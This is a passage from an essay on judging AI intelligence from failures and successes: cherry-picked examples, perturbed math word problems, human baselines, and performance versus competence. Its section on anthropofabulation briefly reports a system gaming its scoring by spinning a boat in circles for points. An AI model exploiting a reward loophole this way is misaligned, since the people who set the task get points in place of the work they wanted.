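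Hand-picked successes mislead in the same way. A system that is right only 5% of the time still answers about 500 of 10,000 questions correctly, which is more than enough for promotional material. Meyer's own evidence is of this kind. He asked three chatbots to translate a sentence like "he sees her" into English and explain the grammar, and they did it well. But he gives no count of successes and failures over a fixed set of tasks. Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report. Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that announcements of new systems usually feature tests on which the system beats its competitors.

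Some successes are too difficult to be luck. Nobody guesses a fast method for minimum spanning trees, so even one such result shows that a system can produce it. It doesn't show how often the system fails at similar problems.

Readers who see only the funniest AI answers on social media aren't told how they were chosen, but some critics have been open about their selection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published 157 tests of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They explain that they designed the questions to be hard for such systems, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out those it handled reasonably without keeping a record of them. GPT-3 then succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16, numbers that they call "essentially meaningless".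 In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis describes a later set as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says that he left out about ten correct answers to one story.

### Systematic variation

The critics' best reply is to produce failures by a rule instead of collecting them. The experimenter takes questions that a system answers well, changes all of them in the same way, and measures how far the score falls. Because the questions are chosen by a rule, nobody can pick the embarrassing ones afterwards. The score on the unchanged questions serves as a baseline.

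The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 of the primary-school word problems in GSM-8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and adding conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems and tested 25 models. Each model saw eight worked examples before every problem and wrote out its reasoning.

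They then added a clause to the problems that looks relevant but makes no difference to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

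| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The two changes do not support this equally well.

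Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, and o1-mini improved slightly. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Only 8 of the 20 changed by more than chance could easily explain. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the drop in about half of those eight. Trouble with larger numbers is an arithmetic problem, which is different from being unable to reason. For two models they could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results would not be statistically significant under other researchers' assumptions, though they don't think this matters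 much to their argument.

The irrelevant clause is much better evidence, because the drops in accuracy are so large. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This mistake is harder to excuse than the one about the kiwis, where a reader might suspect that the small fruit don't count, since school problems seldom mention a number for no reason.

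Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, before the question. These examples should have made the right method obvious, but some models' performance did not recover, although several weaker models improved a lot.

Even so, "cannot reason" is too strong for o1-preview, which ignored the useless clause and got the right answer more than three-quarters of the time. A model that could not tell relevant from irrelevant information would not score that high, which suggests that o1-preview has this ability but applies it unreliably. The critics' description is much more accurate for Phi-3-mini, which scored 18%.

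Later models do better, though not perfectly. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 more recent model configurations on problems with new names and numbers, running each item at least five times. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. At the medium reasoning setting, it fell more for the newer GPT-5.1 (5.2 points) than for GPT-5 (1.3 points).

They then rewrote the stories while keeping the numbers and the calculation. A plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. The new stories lowered scores by 4.0 points on the original problems. On problems that already had new names and numbers, they lowered scores by about 5.9 points, in addition to the 2.4 points lost from the new names and numbers alone. The drops were this large partly because a filter removed many rewrites on which three other models had all agreed, since those were likely to be too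 easy. A random set of rewrites would probably have lowered scores less.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 starting problems and found that distracting context made the older GPT-4o-mini collapse, but not OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the irrelevant-clause test and added a control, a neutral sentence of the same length containing the same number. When models wrote out their reasoning, the neutral sentence lowered accuracy by about 5 points and the relevant-looking clause lowered it by about twice as much. A neutral sentence without any number had almost no effect. So part of the drop comes from the stray number itself, and the rest comes from the clause's misleading meaning.

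The original study established a weakness in the models of 2024, but its percentages don't apply to language models in general. If no model of this type could separate relevant from irrelevant facts, the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash should have collapsed too.

### Whether models outgrow their published failures

In 2022, Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what it means when a new model succeeds on an example that an older one failed. Alexander's *My Bet* described a cycle in which a company releases an AI and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that those tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same type can do them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial tasks.

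To support this, Alexander put Marcus's old questions to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is. One question involved putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. GPT-2's total was five, and the newer model's was three. On six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave the newer version a score of 4.5 out of 6.

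Alexander also thought the wording of the questions caused some of the failures. Asked to continue "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", both models wrote "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but an American who mentions speaking a language fluently usually means one other than English. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English".

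Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning their whole set of questions, about 80 after removing repeats. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few questions. The new version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it also failed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. For example, if six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven frogs on the log, which the model answered correctly in 2020, but in 2022 it answered five.

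They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but never deterioration. Suppose a system gets each of these questions right half the time, at random. If it is retested on six questions it has just failed, it will get at least four right about a third of the time without having improved. Alexander's result on the six GPT-3 questions is therefore weak evidence of progress, though his case on GPT-2 is better. The two sides also marked answers differently. Both got nearly the same answer to a question about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. Alexander gave it half a point, while Davis and Marcus marked it as a failure, partly because the answer they got added that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather.

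In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but argued that the general problems remained. He said the models still lacked what he calls cognitive models of the world, so people could still easily make them fail. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

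In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned down the bet because he expected Marcus to win it. Two people who could choose any questions and had a whole day to look would find failures even in a very good system, so the result could not have shown who was right.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus protested that he had called the failures evidence, never proof. He put the chance that AI needs a fundamentally new approach at 90%, and Alexander's forecasts implied 60%. Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. That is a far better test than another list of failures, because he committed to it in advance.

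Humanity's First Exam partly supports both Alexander's and Marcus's predictions. Alexander thought it 66% likely that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Astra's score of 97.8% is some evidence for this, because the questions, mostly about pictures, were written to defeat models. Marcus expected people to still be able to find failures, and the exam is a collection of them. Neither result shows whether making models bigger would have been enough, since companies have also changed how they train models.

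### Learning or training on the example

When a model correctly answers a question it used to get wrong, it may have learned the skill, or the question and its answer may have ended up in its training data. Marcus raised the second possibility and noted that outsiders could not check it because companies keep their training data secret.

Asking new questions that need the same skill is an indirect way to check whether a model has only learned the published examples. A model that can add one trophy to two should also be able to add two spoons to five. If it gets only the trophy question right, it has probably seen that question before. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's to see whether OpenAI had added the published examples by hand, and concluded that it had not.

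Singh and colleagues found signs of this kind of memory. Some faulty rewrites changed the numbers so that the old answer no longer fitted, but models still gave it. When the researchers applied their method to other benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 5% on a well-known set from 2022 and hardly at all on two sets from 2024 and 2025. Memorisation would produce that pattern, although the sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

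Marcus's objection may still hold even if a model succeeds on close variants. A model trained on thousands of problems about adding objects on tables could pass any similar test with trophies or spoons and still be very bad at keeping track of who has left a party. The new questions have to cover the full range of the ability that someone claims the model has learned.

### What a report of a failure should state

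Anyone who publishes a failure should say whether it came from the first question they tried, the worst of several hundred, or a set they had fixed beforehand. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the system answers 90% or 99.5% of questions correctly. Anyone who discarded questions that the system answered well should also say how many.

People who report a failure should also say how often it recurs, both when they repeat the exact question and when they change its details. An error in one of twenty tries is a reliability problem, but an error in all twenty and in most variants suggests that the system lacks an ability it needs to answer the question.

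A report that AI can't do something should also name the model, its settings and the wording of the instructions, because each can change the result. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 most of their questions twice, once at a setting where it always chose the most likely continuation and once with some randomness. One question described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 gave the birthplace as Barcelona at the first setting and Tokyo at the second. Długosz and colleagues found that eight models did significantly worse on the new word problems, but five of the eight showed no significant drop under any of four other prompt formats.

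Finally, a report of an AI failure should say how people do on the same question under the same conditions. Most reports include no human results. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that one would not expect such variable results from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they tested no schoolchildren. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with 63% for GPT-3, though one child is a very small sample.

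## Which humans the machine is compared with

Alexander's five-year-old and the adults who took Humanity's First Exam with pen and paper are both human baselines, and a headline could call a model that beat either of them "better than humans". Even careful definitions don't specify which humans they mean. Chen and colleagues' *Nature* article starts from the idea that a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a line that readers discuss in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A system could qualify without being able to prove theorems or play chess well if "a human" means a typical adult, but no person would qualify if it means the best human at each task.

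### Five comparisons

Someone who compares a model with "humans" may have any of these in mind:

- the average adult, which suits claims about what most people can do
- an expert, which suits claims about doing a professional's work
- the best individual, which suits claims about the limits of human ability at one task
- the majority vote of a group, which removes some individual slips
- humanity as a whole, which can do anything that at least one person has done

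The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, shows how much a comparison depends on which humans are chosen. It has three short questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

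Frederick's combined results cover 3,428 people in 35 studies, according to *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* Suppose that a machine gets two of the three questions right:

| Humans in the comparison | Their score out of 3 | Machine with a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring sample | 0.57 on average | Wins |
| Everyone | 1.24 on average | Wins |
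| Highest-scoring sample | 2.18 on average | Loses |
| Any of the 17% who made no mistake | 3 | Loses |
| Majority vote, if most people miss every question | 0 | Wins |

The last row may look odd, but a group can do worse than its members because voting exaggerates whatever most people do. If five people are each right 81% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 95% of the time. If each is right only a third of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. People tend to choose the same wrong answer, so extra voters correct fewer mistakes than this calculation suggests.

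A critic can make any system look bad by comparing it on each task with someone who is good at that task, such as a number theorist for proofs, a grandmaster for chess and a passer-by for everyday tasks involving coffee mugs. Any real person would also lose to this combination of people. A defender can skew the comparison in the system's favor by using the average adult for logic puzzles and leaving out the tasks that the average adult finds easy.

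The right comparison group depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can read X-rays should compare it with radiologists. If the claim is only that a system has some intelligence, even the average adult is too high a standard, because people who score below average are intelligent too.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take for a licence to practise, and had scored around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the reported score of 298 for the sake of argument and examined which test-takers it had been compared with.

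The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The best match Martínez found for OpenAI's figure was a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than others. These are GPT-4's approximate percentiles against four groups, where 90 means a better score than 90% of the group:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
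|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 to 48 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Compared with people who qualified as lawyers, it scored around the middle overall and near the bottom on the essays, so "the top 10%" did not mean that it had outperformed nine in ten lawyers.

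The last two rows are estimates. No one had published separate scores for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that they followed a bell curve, took the average (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. For the people who passed, he removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark, and gives both 45 and 48 as the result. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated the percentile rejected his conclusion. But his July figure, which is already far from 90, doesn't depend on the bell curve.

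Even an accurate percentile would not have shown how GPT-4 compares with practising lawyers. Martínez considers the exam effectively "open-book" for GPT-4, because it was trained on so much text. He adds that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. Percentiles are just as easy to misread today, although GPT-4 is now an old model and its scores don't show what current models can do.

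### How the people took the test

Testers can recruit similar people and still get very different baselines. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about pictures, drawn from ten AI benchmarks. The researchers showed each picture either for 80 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as the person liked. They showed the question either before the picture or only afterwards. In the main study each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

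People who got a glimpse before seeing the question were right 66.9% of the time, while those who knew the question and could take their time were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first score but only 6 beat the second. Seven models were therefore better or worse than humans depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which most benchmark papers don't report.

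Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 reported a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution.

Readers therefore can't tell why published baselines differ from new ones. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, came with a human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% on a sample of its questions, under the best of their four conditions. They don't say the original score was a mistake. Their own participants couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. On one V\* question, no more than two people in five answered correctly under any condition, while 13 of the 14 models that read picture and question together did. A majority vote of those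 people would be wrong and the average person would do worse than a coin toss, but humanity as a whole would get it right, because some people did.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they want, since that is closest to how a model takes the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests on chemistry and biology, covers the choice of people more fully. Between them, the two works ask testers to:

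- give people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring, or state the differences
- state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
- state how long people had and what tools or reference works they could use
- let people zoom in where the answer depends on fine detail, or warn readers that the screen limited the score
- report how far the participants agreed with each other
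- explain the absence of a human baseline, and offer another point of reference, such as the judgement of experts

The rule about answer options affects human accuracy, which fell by 16 to 21 percentage points when Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on some of the questions.

Companies could easily follow most of these rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were in none of them.

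### What human failures establish

The parity argument works only if people who count as intelligent also fail, and many do. About 59% of the answers in Frederick's data were wrong.

Another well-known trap is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a trap for perception. Two equally long lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after you measure them.

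One intelligent person who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require the correct answer, "5 cents". A critic who cites a model's failure at the problem therefore can't assume that anything intelligent would solve it.

The argument does not apply to every task. People fail at the bat-and-ball problem, but this doesn't show that an intelligent being could fail to count four mugs. To extend the argument to the mugs, a defender would need people who miscount them, or a reason to think the two mistakes have the same kind of cause. For tasks that almost everyone can do, people who fail are hard to find, apart from those with a specific impairment such as blindness.

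Nobody concludes that those people lack intelligence, but psychologists do treat such mistakes as some evidence of how intelligent a person is. *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource 16 sample test* cites several researchers who found that people with higher scores on the reflection test also tend to do better on tests of cognitive ability, and it treats the reflection test as ultimately a measure of intelligence. A psychologist might therefore slightly lower their estimate of a person's intelligence if the person answers "10 cents." By the same reasoning, a model's failure could be evidence that it has less intelligence without showing that it has none. The parity argument is a much better answer to critics who say that AI lacks intelligence than to those who say that it has less than people suppose.

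How strongly a failure counts against a machine's intelligence depends on how many intelligent beings fail the same test. Suppose we think it 50% likely that a system is intelligent, and that an unintelligent one would certainly fail. If 60% of intelligent beings fail too, a failure lowers the probability to 37.5%. If only 2% of them fail, it lowers the probability to about 2%. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they cite failures with coffee mugs, which few people share, than when they cite the bat-and-ball problem. But the calculation takes its failure rates from people, and those who think AI failures show a difference will object that an intelligent machine needn't find the same things easy.

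Like the calculator's inability to write a sonnet, a failure that people share is no evidence of intelligence.

### Whether people's errors go away

Critics reply that people make these mistakes because they are in a hurry or don't care, and would get the answer right with more time, a reward or some teaching. If so, a machine that still fails under the best conditions would be failing for a different reason.

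Frederick and Andrew Meyer (not Bertrand Meyer, who challenged AI's critics) tested part of this reply in 59 studies with more than 70,000 people. They put warnings next to the bat-and-ball problem, such as a note that many people miss it because they don't check their answer. Upworthy's *50% of Ivy League students get this basic math problem wrong* quotes them as saying that the warnings helped "but not by much". In a version with a total of $110, they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still wrote $10. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Byrd, reports that almost half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents even when told outright that it was wrong.

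In the most extreme version of the bat-and-ball problem, researchers gave people the answer and asked them to type the number 5 into the blank, and 23% still got it wrong, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). This seems to me weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because someone who doesn't copy a number from the line above probably hasn't read the line or is joking. Marginal Revolution suggests that participants may have been joking, since they had no money at stake, but doubts that this explains the results.

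Large rewards don't make the errors go away either. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi the reflection test, the selection task and two other standard problems. Some were paid nothing for correct answers, some could earn the usual small laboratory payment, and some could earn a hundred times as much, more than a month's income. People with the highest stakes took 40% longer, so they did try harder. But their answers improved very little or not at all, and the bias didn't come close to disappearing on any of the four problems. The largest gains came from people relying less on their first intuition. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) combined 118 studies of the reflection test, with 44,558 participants, and found no effect of money.

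Teaching looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* compared groups ranging from students to professors and found that those with the least mathematical training made most of the errors on the bat-and-ball problem. That doesn't prove that training removes the error, because people who avoid such errors may be more likely to study mathematics.

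So the critics' reply holds for some people and not others. Meyer and Frederick separate the "careless", who correct their answer when told that it is wrong, from the "hopeless", who can't or won't. Models also vary, and solved examples helped some of those that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested much more than others. A critic using this reply has to show that a particular machine error persists despite help that would remove the human one.

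### Anthropofabulation

Critics can also go wrong by comparing machines with idealized people who make no such mistakes. Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) calls this "anthropofabulation". It combines anthropocentric bias with an exaggerated view of human performance, based on introspection and tradition instead of experiments.

Buckner takes the idea from research on animals. In some studies that compared children with chimpanzees, the children sat in the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen. The experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by members of their own species. Some tests also used objects familiar to humans but strange to apes. He argues that the researchers overlooked these differences because they assumed that human ability could not depend on such support.

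Buckner finds the same fault in common criticisms of neural networks, including the claim that they need far more examples than people do. We would ordinarily count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so the infant gets at least 6,000 views of the toy in that time, and the brain replays and recombines experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count.

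This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Successive views of a toy are nearly identical, so 6,000 of them teach much less than 6,000 different toys would. Buckner himself reports that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000. Lee's brain would have had to replay every game at least 2,000 times to match that.

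I find his other examples more convincing. People don't reliably know the reasons for their own decisions, yet critics complain that nobody can see why a network made a decision. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose between options, distract them, and then hand them the option they rejected. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch.

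Critics also complain that networks exploit loopholes in scoring rules. One system learned to spin a boat in endless circles for points instead of finishing the race. Buckner points to players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earned them a little experience. People blame the game's designers for this rather than concluding that the players failed to understand the game.

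Buckner also distrusts the demand for "real" or "genuine" learning. Some critics have restricted the term to cases in which a learner can justify what they know from formal definitions, as in a mathematical proof, but that standard would exclude children learning to walk.

He wrote before the current language models and deliberately left language out. He argues that critics who mark a machine down for a fault must mark people down for it too, but he doesn't claim that rebutting these criticisms shows networks are intelligent. AI's defenders must be just as fair, since they can just as easily understate human ability, for instance by measuring human reasoning with unpaid volunteers who may not have read the question.

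### The argument from success

Defenders do not have to rely on excuses for failure. They can also argue from what AI does well:

1. An AI system succeeds at a task that most people cannot do.
2. A person who succeeded at that task would have to be intelligent.
3. So the system is intelligent.

Some striking cases for the first line now come from mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model behind the network method, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also helped improve a famous result about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

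Before its release, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least a decade, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. A computer program checked every step of the proofs. The text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra by dropping ten previously unsolved math solutions* reports.

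No one had solved these questions before the model did, so comparing it with the average adult or an expert is no longer useful.

The usual objection is that a pocket calculator outdoes nearly everyone at arithmetic, but hardly anyone considers it intelligent. Chen and colleagues, who believe that current AI has general intelligence, agree that a calculator lacks it. The argument uses a claim about people, in its second line, to draw a conclusion about a machine. As with Chollet's example of chess, a skill that indicates wider ability in a person need not indicate it in a machine.

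A defender of Astra might answer that the calculator's designers knew a procedure that was certain to produce the right product, while nobody knew one that was certain to produce a proof for 186. This is a better answer than saying that Astra's results are new, because a calculator's answer may also be new if nobody has ever multiplied the two numbers. Astra also did well at many other tasks, including writing software, operating computers and ARC-AGI-3, where it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. The calculator objection defeats an inference from any single success, but it is much weaker against a long and varied list of successes.

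Chen and colleagues rely on such a list. They write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in a comment on Daily Nous that it is fair to ask more of a machine. When we judge a person's answers, we already know that a human brain produced them, which is evidence that they came about the way our own do. He compares it to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people are working hard to make things that look like apples.

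Maudlin is right that the same test score can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. This is a reason to want more, and more varied, evidence about the machine, but it doesn't establish how much would be enough. When another reader asked whether good enough results alone could ever convince him, Maudlin said no, because what matters to him is how the system produces them.

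## Failing a test and lacking the ability

Maudlin asks how a system produces its successes, and the same question applies to its failures. A student can fail an exam out of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a given test. Competence is the underlying ability to meet that standard under suitable conditions.

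The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between performance and competence to explain why people who know their language well still make mistakes in it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. She may also fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because her memory is limited. But if she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, it's because she doesn't know Mandarin.

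Researchers can often tell a failed test from a missing ability by changing the conditions. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have clumsy hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the infants stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, so they did expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, live with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

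The infants' hands and the chimpanzee's vocal tract are auxiliary factors, which affect a test score but are not part of the ability being tested. Anyone who concludes from an AI's failure that it lacks an ability has to rule such factors out.

### Species-fair comparisons

Firestone wants researchers to compare people and machines with the same care, and he describes three ways to make the comparisons "species-fair". His examples come from computer vision, where networks that recognise ordinary photographs well also make bizarre mistakes.

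Testers can give the machine a human limitation. A photograph of a cat can be altered so slightly that no person notices, yet a network no longer labels it a cat. Some of this difference lies in the eye rather than in what the mind does with the image, although critics took it as a sign that networks and people process images in radically different ways. A network receives every pixel of the file, whereas a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues, whose experiment Firestone recounts, designed alterations to fool networks even after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats took on doglike features, and people who glimpsed them called them dogs.

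Testers can also impose one of the machine's limitations on people. Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks confidently label them "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person can call such an image "some stripes above a swirl", but AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "none of these". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 such images, each with two labels, one chosen by AlexNet and one drawn at random from the labels for the other images. Asked to pick the machine's label, people were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

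This agreement was fragile. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data, including a version in which people chose from all 48 labels at once. On average, people picked the network's label for about five of the 48 images. Guessing would have produced one match, but no one agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

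The choice of wrong labels also mattered. The network had labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Someone who must choose between "volcano" and a random word may well pick "volcano" because lava is orange. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve about as well. With such rival labels, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The network's confidence in its label was over 99%, even though all the rivals were on its list. So although the fixed list explains why the network gave a silly answer, it doesn't explain such high confidence in that particular one.

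The remaining method is to adapt the test to each participant. Psychologists who study how animals learn from rewards give rats water and human adults money, because money doesn't motivate rats. Ullman and colleagues found that people could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but that their accuracy collapsed once the patch shrank below a certain size. Networks got worse only gradually. The team took this as a fundamental difference, but it had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as suddenly. People and networks still need different patches, as Firestone grants, but that is a much smaller difference than Ullman's team had supposed.

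One failure remained after all of this. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge simple drawings of two shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether the shapes touched, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether they were the same. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still could not beat chance after a million. Firestone concludes that networks of this design really did lack the ability, since blurred vision did not explain the failure, people and machines had the same two possible answers, and even ducklings manage similar tasks.

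### What can hold a language model back

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) object to the assumption that a language model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. They observe that researchers readily ask whether a model passed without having the ability, but seldom whether it failed despite having it. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause such failures.

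The most familiar kind is a demand that the test adds to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether models can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version they asked the model which sentence was more correct and had it reply with 1 or 2. In the other they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models generally did better on the second version. To answer the question, a model must understand it, compare two sentences and match its choice to a number, none of which is part of knowing that "that chairs" is wrong.

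Hu and Frank compared 13 models of different sizes and found that the gap between the two methods generally shrank as models grew. Failing to answer a question about grammar is therefore weaker evidence of missing grammatical knowledge in a small model than in a large one. They also distinguish reducing a test's demands from making the test more lenient. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, whereas putting the same sums into a story changes what the candidate has to do besides arithmetic.

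A test can also place different demands on people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, as in "The dogs that the man near the houses owns bark". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given each item with no introduction. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Lampinen gave the models a similar introduction by putting a few examples before the questions. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

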